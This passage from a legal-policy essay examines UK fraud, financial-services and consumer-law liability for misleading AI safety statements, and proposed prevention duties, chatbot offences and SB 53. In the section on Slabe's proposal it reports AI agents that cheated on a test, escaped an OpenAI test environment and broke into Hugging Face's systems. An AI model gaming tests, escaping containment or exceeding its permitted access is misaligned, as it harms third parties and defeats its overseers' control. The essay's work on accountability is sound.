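The case also shows how little outsiders can check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. Investigators can demand such documents, but customers and investors who never see them may not know there is anything to report.

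### Silence

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model and tells nobody has made no representation, so its silence can be fraud only if it has a legal duty to disclose the ability. That duty can come from legislation, a contract or a relationship of trust, such as the one between a trustee and a beneficiary.

Fraud law therefore does not require developers to publish much of what they say about safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with revealing a lot of new information in August that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for its model GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. An open refusal like this misleads nobody about whether a report exists. But the rule gives developers a reason to say less, because a 186-page risk report contains far more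 statements that could turn out to be misleading than a two-line announcement.

Customers can create a legal duty to disclose by contract. Hogan Lovells' *AI-washing*, an article on exaggerated claims about AI, advises companies to write disclosure duties into their agreements with AI suppliers. If a bank's contract requires the developer to report failed safety tests, an employee of the developer who dishonestly hides a failed test in order to keep the bank's business may commit fraud without making any false statement.

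### How the fraud offence applies to each kind of statement

| Statement | What it asserts | Who usually relies on it | Is money or property at stake? | UK connection for a US developer | Could it be a base fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | A fact | Business customers, investors, AISI | Usually, when the developer uses it to sell or raise money | Likely if a British customer or investor pays | Yes, if the person dishonestly makes a claim they know is or might be misleading |
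| Safeguard | A fact that may change | Business customers, subscribers | Usually | Likely if British customers pay | Yes, but not if the person honestly believes the safeguard works |
| Promise | A present intention | Governments, the public, some customers | Often not | Uncertain unless someone makes the promise in the UK or a British customer pays because of it | Only if the person doesn't intend to keep it, or knows they might not be able to |
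| Overall judgement | An opinion | Investors, officials, the public | Sometimes | Likely if British investors or customers pay | Only if the person doesn't hold the opinion, or knows that it implies something false |

### The comparison with environmental claims

Lawyers already expect prosecutors to apply the offence to false environmental claims. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *How does the failure to prevent fraud offence raise the stakes* (2025) that "greenwashing" used to carry mainly regulatory penalties but can now lead to a criminal conviction, relying on the Home Office's timber and river examples. Safety statements resemble these claims because buyers usually can't check them. A hospital can't repeat a developer's tests, just as an investor can't inspect a distant forest.

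Hogan Lovells applies similar reasoning to AI, suggesting that a supplier who overstates what an AI payroll system can do may be committing fraud, and that the supplier's company may be liable if a sales partner misleads customers for the company's benefit. In March 2024, two American investment firms agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the US financial regulator accused them of claiming AI capabilities they didn't have.

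The comparison has limits. A buyer will soon discover that a payroll system doesn't work, but may never discover that a supposedly safe model can help to design a weapon, because they have no reason to ask it. Model testing also has fewer settled standards than timber tracing, so the defence could more easily find an expert who considers the disputed statement fair.

Mishcon de Reya also warns that companies could face prosecution for failing to prevent "misleading or unsubstantiated claims". This is sensible advice for a cautious company, but it overstates the offence's reach. An employee who honestly believes an unsubstantiated claim does not commit a base fraud by making it, so the employer has not failed to prevent one.

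### Misleading investors

Prosecutors have an alternative to fraud when a safety statement may influence investors. Under section 89 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, a person commits a crime by doing any of the following:

- making a statement that they know is false or misleading in a material respect
- making a statement that is false or misleading in a material respect, while being reckless about whether it is
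- dishonestly concealing material facts

The person must also intend to induce someone to make or avoid certain investment deals, or to use or not use the rights that an investment gives them, or must be reckless about whether this may happen.

The prosecutor has to prove dishonesty only for concealment. A Pinsent Masons guide to an earlier version of the offence says that a reckless statement counted whether or not the person was dishonest. The *Financial Services Act 2012 Explanatory Notes* describe section 89 as largely restating that version. The prosecutor also doesn't have to prove an intention to gain money.

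As in Jes Staley's case, recklessness still depends on what the person was actually thinking. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that a model has passed every safety test, knowing that several results haven't arrived. A jury could convict her under section 89 even if it wasn't sure she had been dishonest. If she sincerely but wrongly believed that all the results had arrived, she would not be guilty.

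The offence covers only kinds of investment specified by the Treasury, such as shares, so it doesn't cover the sale of model access to a bank. But the statement doesn't have to be made to an investor, so a chief executive's remark in a newspaper interview could be enough if she realised it might lead people to buy shares. The earlier version of the offence expressly covered promises and forecasts, whereas section 89 mentions only statements. A court could still treat a promise as a statement of what the speaker intends.

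Section 89 is easier than the Fraud Act to apply to a US developer. Its territorial test is met if someone made the statement in or from the UK, if the person it might influence is there, or if the deal would take place there. A misleading call from California to a London investment fund would meet this test even if the fund decided not to invest.

A related offence in section 90 may require even less. It covers conduct that creates a false or misleading impression of the price or value of investments, such as a staged safety demonstration meant to make a developer's shares look more valuable. If the person intends the impression to persuade others to invest, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that they knew it was false or were reckless about it. The defendant has to show that they reasonably believed their conduct would not create a misleading impression, so a sincere but unreasonable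 belief, which would defeat a fraud charge, is no defence. But a safety claim that has only a distant effect on the share price may not create an impression of value.

Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years for either offence. Neither is on the list of base frauds, so a company can't be guilty of failing to prevent either. It can be guilty of either offence through a senior manager under section 250, and then having reasonable procedures is no defence. A reckless press officer would normally be too junior to make the company liable.

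### Misleading consumers

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes furthest in removing the need to prove a guilty mind, but it protects only consumers. A consumer is an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their business, such as a parent who pays for a chatbot at home. Its consumer offences took effect on 6 April 2025.

A company commits an offence if it gives consumers false or misleading information that is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a product. Information can be misleading even if it is true. Omitting information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision is also an offence, so a developer can't always avoid liability by saying nothing.

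Reed Smith (2025) describes these as strict liability offences. Prosecutors don't have to find one person who knew enough to be dishonest, so they could pursue a developer whose engineer, analyst and press officer each knew only part of the truth. The statement must still be likely to affect a purchase or another decision about the product. A false claim that child safety experts tested a chatbot for teenagers could easily do so, but a misleading estimate of how much AI speeds up a developer's research probably wouldn't affect many subscriptions.

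One of the offences does have a mental element. A company commits it by knowingly or recklessly falling short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect. The Act gives "reckless" an unusually wide meaning here. A company that never considers whether it is meeting the standard counts as reckless, even if it has no reason to suspect a problem.

A company has a defence to the strict liability offences if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, and that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident, another person, information from another person or something else beyond its control. Tesco used essentially this defence in 1971.

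Section 250 may have weakened the company's due diligence defence. Under the 2024 Act, a person whose act or omission causes the company's offence is also guilty of it, unless they have a defence of their own. If that person is a senior manager, a prosecutor could argue that section 250 makes the company guilty through the manager, even if the company proves its own due diligence. The company would reply that Parliament can't have intended to remove the defence indirectly. No court appears to have settled this.

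Under the Act, a company also misleads consumers if it claims to follow a code of conduct but breaks one of its requirements. The rule applies only if the requirement leaves the company no discretion and compliance can be verified. In the Seoul dispute, a promise to involve outside evaluators "as appropriate" would fail the first condition. Breaking a code in this way is not a crime, although regulators can act against it.

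An individual can go to prison for up to two years for a consumer offence, and company officers can be guilty if they consented to the offence or if it resulted from their neglect. Prosecutors must start a case within three years of the offence or one year of discovering it, whichever is earlier. That deadline may be too early if a model's flaw takes years to emerge.

A regulatory fine is more likely than a trial. Reed Smith notes that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the rules without going to court. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global turnover and an individual up to £300,000, according to Browne Jacobson (2025).

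### Reasonable procedures for safety statements

A large developer accused of failing to prevent fraud would have to show that its procedures dealt with the risk of staff lying about safety. The Home Office guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, allows industries to write their own more detailed advice, but a court would not have to follow that advice.

Browne Jacobson advises directors to keep a record of the evidence for their claims about AI. For a test result, the record should identify the exact version of the model, the date, the raw scores, any failed runs and anything the developer left out. Someone who wasn't involved should be able to trace the published sentence back to the test. In the crashed-test example, such a record would have given the report's author the engineer's log. For an overall judgement, the record should also include the main reasons for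 doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does some of this in public. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, sets out eight claims and four ways the assessment might be wrong.

Mishcon de Reya recommends legal clearance of environmental claims before publication. A safety statement also needs a technical reviewer, because a lawyer may not recognise a faulty test. That reviewer should not work in marketing or earn a bonus for launching on time, and must be able to stop publication. The review should cover press releases and sales slides as well as the full report, because summaries tend to omit qualifications. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's estimate without its restriction to well-specified tasks. A developer's press office could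 make the same kind of omission.

Outside reviewers can help, but their independence depends on the terms they work under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but that it had made no redactions and they had not changed their conclusions. A developer that keeps such powers should at least let reviewers tell readers when it uses them.

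Each claim should apply to a named version of the model and expire when that version changes, unless someone checks it again. Developers can monitor a safeguard by regularly sending it requests that it should block. Doing this daily could reveal a broken filter within a day instead of eleven months. The developer also needs a list of the customers and investors who received the claim so that it can tell them if the claim turns out to be wrong, because quietly changing a web page won't help a bank that signed its contract in March.

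Ordinary whistleblowing channels are designed for people who suspect wrongdoing, but a tester may just think a summary is too optimistic. Testers should be able to add an objection to the evidence file and get a written answer from whoever approves the statement. If they still disagree, they should be able to go to the board without going through the product team. Some managers may dislike this because a written objection could later help a prosecutor prove that the author knew a statement might be misleading. But an author who has to answer the objection before publication will also find it much harder to avoid asking whether the statement is misleading.

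## Should AI developers have a prevention duty of their own?

A developer can mislead a customer without anyone committing fraud if the engineer who saw a safety test fail never speaks to the colleague who writes up the test. Parliament could close that gap by giving AI developers a prevention duty that doesn't depend on anybody's dishonesty. The duty could cover the harm that AI systems cause or what developers tell people about safety. A recent proposal modelled on section 199, the offence of failure to prevent fraud, would cover harm.

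### Slabe's proposal

In July 2026, AI agents trying to cheat on a test escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 agents took part. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that the attack was criminal in substance but that no offence squarely fits it. The agents aren't legal persons, and both English and American law focus on whether a human being had a guilty mind. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe thinks was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

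Slabe would create a new offence, for which a prosecutor would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold
- the defendant developed the system and deployed it, either publicly or inside the company

The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing such harm, or from materially helping or encouraging it.

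Slabe takes the defence and the burden of proof from section 199 but doesn't require a base fraud. The company would have to prove its defence even if nobody had been dishonest or careless. He describes the result as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. That reversal is harder to justify here than in fraud cases, where the prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed a crime. A high threshold for harm would make it easier to justify, because prosecutors could use the offence only after something serious had gone wrong.

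### Diamantis and strict liability

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the rules of attribution instead. As Slabe describes the idea, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's, much as an employee's does in American law. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

Slabe calls this elegant but objects that a company's precautions would have no bearing on its guilt, an objection critics also make to the senior manager rule. He adds that a pattern may be hard to prove, since 700 agents attacking one company could count as a pattern or as a single event. Prosecutors would also have to fit an AI system's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime. A person is guilty of hacking only if they know they aren't authorised to use the computer, so a court would have to decide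 how a company can know that through its software. Under Slabe's offence, the prosecutor would only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's system.

Strict liability, under which precautions are no defence, would be simpler still. Gabriel Weil has proposed it for civil claims, so even careful developers would have to compensate victims. Slabe is sympathetic to this, but he thinks a criminal conviction should express condemnation, which makes little sense if the company can prove it did everything right. He also argues that convicting careful developers would discourage valuable work. That argument is weaker, because strict civil liability would cost careful developers money too.

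Slabe expects few convictions and mainly hopes to change how companies behave. The bribery and tax evasion offences have led to few convictions, and there is only limited evidence that they changed behaviour.

The offence Slabe proposes would affect safety statements only indirectly. In the invented case of the crashed test, the developer would commit the offence only if the model it sold to the bank went on to cause serious harm. A trial might then expose the faulty report, but too late to help the bank decide whether to buy.

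### The Lords' amendments on unsafe chatbots

Parliament considered a harsher law on harmful AI systems in spring 2026 and rejected it. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed a group of amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Lords approved on 18 March. One of them, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot if:

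- it produced content that promoted terrorism, threatened national security or encouraged activity that threatened public safety
- nobody had assessed the risk of it producing such content
- the provider had identified that risk but took no steps to manage it before release

The maximum penalty was five years in prison. For users under 18, the amendments also covered content such as pornography and encouragement of suicide or eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

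The rule about dangerous content had no defence of reasonable precautions, so it was stricter than Slabe's offence. The two rules about risk assessment were easier to satisfy, because a provider that carried out a superficial assessment and found nothing might not have broken either.

MPs rejected the amendments on 14 April. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones told them that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law. She preferred to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to foreign companies. Hanson and Levitt (2026) had explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act already covered some chatbots, but not those that draw only on their underlying model and don't let users share content.

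Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments, complaining that the government was offering "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament's account of the debate. She lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), so her offences did not become law. RPC still described them as pending in June, but the Bill had received royal assent on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that the final Act would instead bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Ministers need to make regulations to do this, and promised to report on progress by the end of 2026.

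### An offence of failing to prevent misleading statements

A duty to prevent misleading safety statements would apply as soon as a developer misled somebody, whether or not its model later caused damage. Parliament could follow section 199 closely and make a large developer guilty if an associated person made a materially misleading safety statement on its behalf. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove dishonesty. The developer would have a defence if it proved it had reasonable procedures for keeping such statements accurate.

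The Act would need to define "misleading" without relying on hindsight. A fair test would compare the impression a statement gives with the information the developer held at the time. An engineer's log would count even if the person who made the statement had never seen it, but a discovery a year later wouldn't. A statement would be material if it could reasonably affect a decision, such as whether to buy the model or ask for more tests. The decision wouldn't have to involve money, so the offence could cover false assurances to a minister or the AI Security Institute (AISI). Such assurances often fall outside fraud law.

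Consumer law already contains strict liability offences with a due diligence defence. This offence would give similar protection to business customers, investors and officials. Ministers probably couldn't create it by adding to the list of base frauds, so Parliament would have to pass a new Act.

### A named executive

Parliament could instead copy the duty of reasonable steps in financial services. Each large developer would name an executive responsible for its safety statements. If the developer issued a misleading statement, a regulator could fine or ban that executive by proving that they hadn't taken the steps a competent person in the job would have. The UK would first need a regulator for AI developers, because AISI can't penalise anyone.

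The Crime and Policing Act contains a narrower precedent. On the day MPs rejected the chatbot offences, they backed criminal liability for technology executives whose companies fail to remove non-consensual intimate images (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the liability is for failing to comply with a formal decision by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom therefore has to set out what is required before those executives can commit the crime, whereas an executive with a general duty to take reasonable steps would have to work that out.

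### Signed certification

Under a certification rule, the chief executive and the head of safety would sign a declaration every six months and before each major release. They would declare that they had checked the developer's current safety statements against the evidence, and that the statements were accurate apart from any problems they listed. Signing a declaration they knew to be false would be a crime. Signing without making the required checks would be a lesser breach, punishable by a regulator's fine.

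The United States has a similar rule for company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act requires chief executives and finance directors of listed companies to certify the companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

These executives vouch for a report's accuracy only as far as they know, which would protect a leader whose staff had told them nothing. They must therefore also certify that they are responsible for controls that bring important information to them, and that they have recently evaluated those controls. An AI law would need the same requirement, or a chief executive could safely sign a declaration about the crashed test if nobody had mentioned the crashes.

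### California's SB 53

California already regulates some of AI developers' safety statements. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

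SB 53 excuses a statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but unreasonable belief is therefore no excuse, though it would be in a British fraud trial. A court would probably consider the developer's checks when deciding whether a statement was reasonable. But the court would still be judging the statement, whereas under a failure-to-prevent offence it would judge the procedures behind it.

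SB 53 is also narrower than the three designs. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a model gives hospital patients safe advice would usually fall outside this definition. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from the larger developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

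### The crashed test under each rule

The table applies these rules to three versions of the invented case. In the first, four honest people each know part of the truth. In the second, the model breaks into three of forty networks, but the author sincerely concludes that it had memorised the solutions and reports "no such ability". In the third, the engineer forges the log to hide the crashes from careful colleagues. The SB 53 entries are based on the assumption that the sentence is about a catastrophic risk.

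| | Failure to prevent misleading statements | Named executive | Certification | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four people each know a part** | Developer guilty unless it proves that its procedures were reasonable | Liable if a competent executive would have had the report checked against the log | Signatories liable if they skipped the required checks | Developer liable unless the sentence was reasonable |
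| **The author dismisses three break-ins** | Developer probably guilty if nobody had to review her conclusion | Probably liable if nobody had to review it | Signatories liable if the required checks included the raw scores and they didn't look | Developer liable if her conclusion was unreasonable, however sincere |
| **The engineer forges the log** | Developer probably not guilty if its checks were sound | Probably not liable | Signatories not liable if they made the required checks | Unclear, because the engineer's bad faith might count as the developer's |

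All four rules could apply to the first version, but fraud law can't. A prosecutor using the failure-to-prevent offence would need little more than the report and the log, and the developer would then have to explain why nobody compared them.

In the second version, the author could avoid misleading anyone by publishing the score of three out of forty with her explanation, so that readers could decide whether they agreed with her. Such a duty therefore wouldn't require courts to settle every scientific dispute about what a model can do, as long as the developer had reported the disputed results.

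### Does the developer have the evidence?

Like the argument for section 199's reversed burden of proof, the argument for a duty starts from the fact that the company holds the evidence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework.

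An opponent could reply that Parliament should give a regulator the right to inspect test records and leave the burden of proof with the prosecutor. But an inspector can find only existing records, and if nobody compared the report with the log, no document will show that the check was skipped.

This is a good reason to make a company prove its procedures. It is a weaker reason to make an individual executive do so, because an executive who has left the company may no longer have access to its files. The argument also works better for test results than for forecasts, because even the developer lacks conclusive evidence about whether next year's model will be safe.

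### Would people look for bad news?

Under fraud law, an executive who never hears about a failed test is safer than one who does. A prevention duty would change this, because failing to ask could itself breach the duty.

However, a developer could also protect itself by saying less, as it can under fraud law. It might replace exact scores with phrases like "extensively tested", or even run fewer tests so that fewer results could contradict its statements.

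Parliament could deal with much of this by requiring a minimum of disclosure. Without that requirement, a duty about statements could easily leave the public knowing less than it does now. Under SB 53, the larger developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A British law could also treat "extensively tested" as misleading if the developer couldn't produce the tests, and reduce penalties for developers that promptly correct their mistakes.

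Developers might also tell AISI less. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, supports regulation but takes this objection seriously. He recommends keeping AISI separate from any new regulator, with strict limits on what the two can share. He also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last without regulation, because a warning from AISI about a new risk could expose a company to negligence claims. If the two bodies were separated, though, AISI might know that a developer's published claim was false and be unable to tell the regulator.

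### Can anyone define reasonable practice?

Experts disagree about how many test trials a developer must run, and how hard it must try to draw out a hidden ability, before it can say that an AI model lacks that ability. A jury would struggle to decide these questions, and developers couldn't be sure in advance what it would decide.

But standards for reporting a test are easier to agree on than standards for designing one. Few people would dispute that a developer should check that the software ran before reporting a score of zero, name the version it tested and disclose failed runs. A court could hold developers to these practices without deciding how many trials are enough. More guidance on testing may also be coming. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that AISI would publish details of new international standards before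 the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

It would be harder to stop paperwork from replacing care, and Ultra Electronics' neglected approval forms illustrate the risk. Certification is particularly vulnerable to this, because a chief executive can collect signed assurances from subordinates who have collected them from their own staff. A regulator could pick published claims at random and give the developer two days to trace each one to the raw results. This would show whether the record-keeping worked, but not whether anybody had thought carefully about the quality of the test.

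### Who would take the blame?

A developer might name a relatively junior executive who had no power to delay a launch, then blame that person when a misleading statement came out. Parliament could make this harder by requiring the named executive to report directly to the board and have the power to stop publication. A chief executive who overruled them should be liable too.

A company would gain less from scapegoating an individual if it were penalised too. After TSB's failed computer migration, regulators fined the bank almost 600 times as much as its chief information officer. Only the company can be guilty of a failure-to-prevent offence, which avoids much of the scapegoating problem, although the company could still dismiss a junior employee and present that as a solution.

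### Developers based abroad

Most leading AI models come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. A British regulator would find it hard to investigate an executive in California, and a ban from British jobs might matter little to them. A corporate offence is more practical. It could apply to foreign developers that mislead people in the UK, and those with British offices or customers would have something to lose. It would hardly affect a Chinese developer that gives its model away online and has no business in Britain.

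Ministers also worry that developers would stop offering their models in the UK. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, blames regulation for existing delays. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. That gap of four percentage points is fairly modest, given that the EU has a far-reaching AI law and the UK doesn't. But the percentages don't show how long the delays lasted or how important the models were.

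A duty to describe models accurately should put off fewer developers than compulsory testing, because developers wouldn't need permission to release a model. Parliament could also reduce the burden by using SB 53's definitions where the two laws overlap, since the leading American developers already have to comply with SB 53. Ritchie goes further and argues that regulation would give Britain more to bargain with in negotiations with companies and other governments.

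### UK legislation in December 2026

The UK has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI models. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later described a bill the government was drafting, but the government has not introduced it.

Two parliamentary committees have since pressed for legislation. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and complained that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would give developers due diligence duties. In November the Business,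 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm as one of five approaches that may be necessary. Like Slabe's offence, that duty would be about harm, although the committee separately wants safety claims to be verified.

The government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wants developers to be open about what they know and independent experts to check how they manage risks. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models, warning that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to foreign technology (Business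 Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

Yet in October, according to Smith, the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The Bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. It had not become law by the end of November. An inspector with these powers might find that a developer's safety statement contradicted its logs, but the clause, as Smith describes it, would not make the statement an offence.
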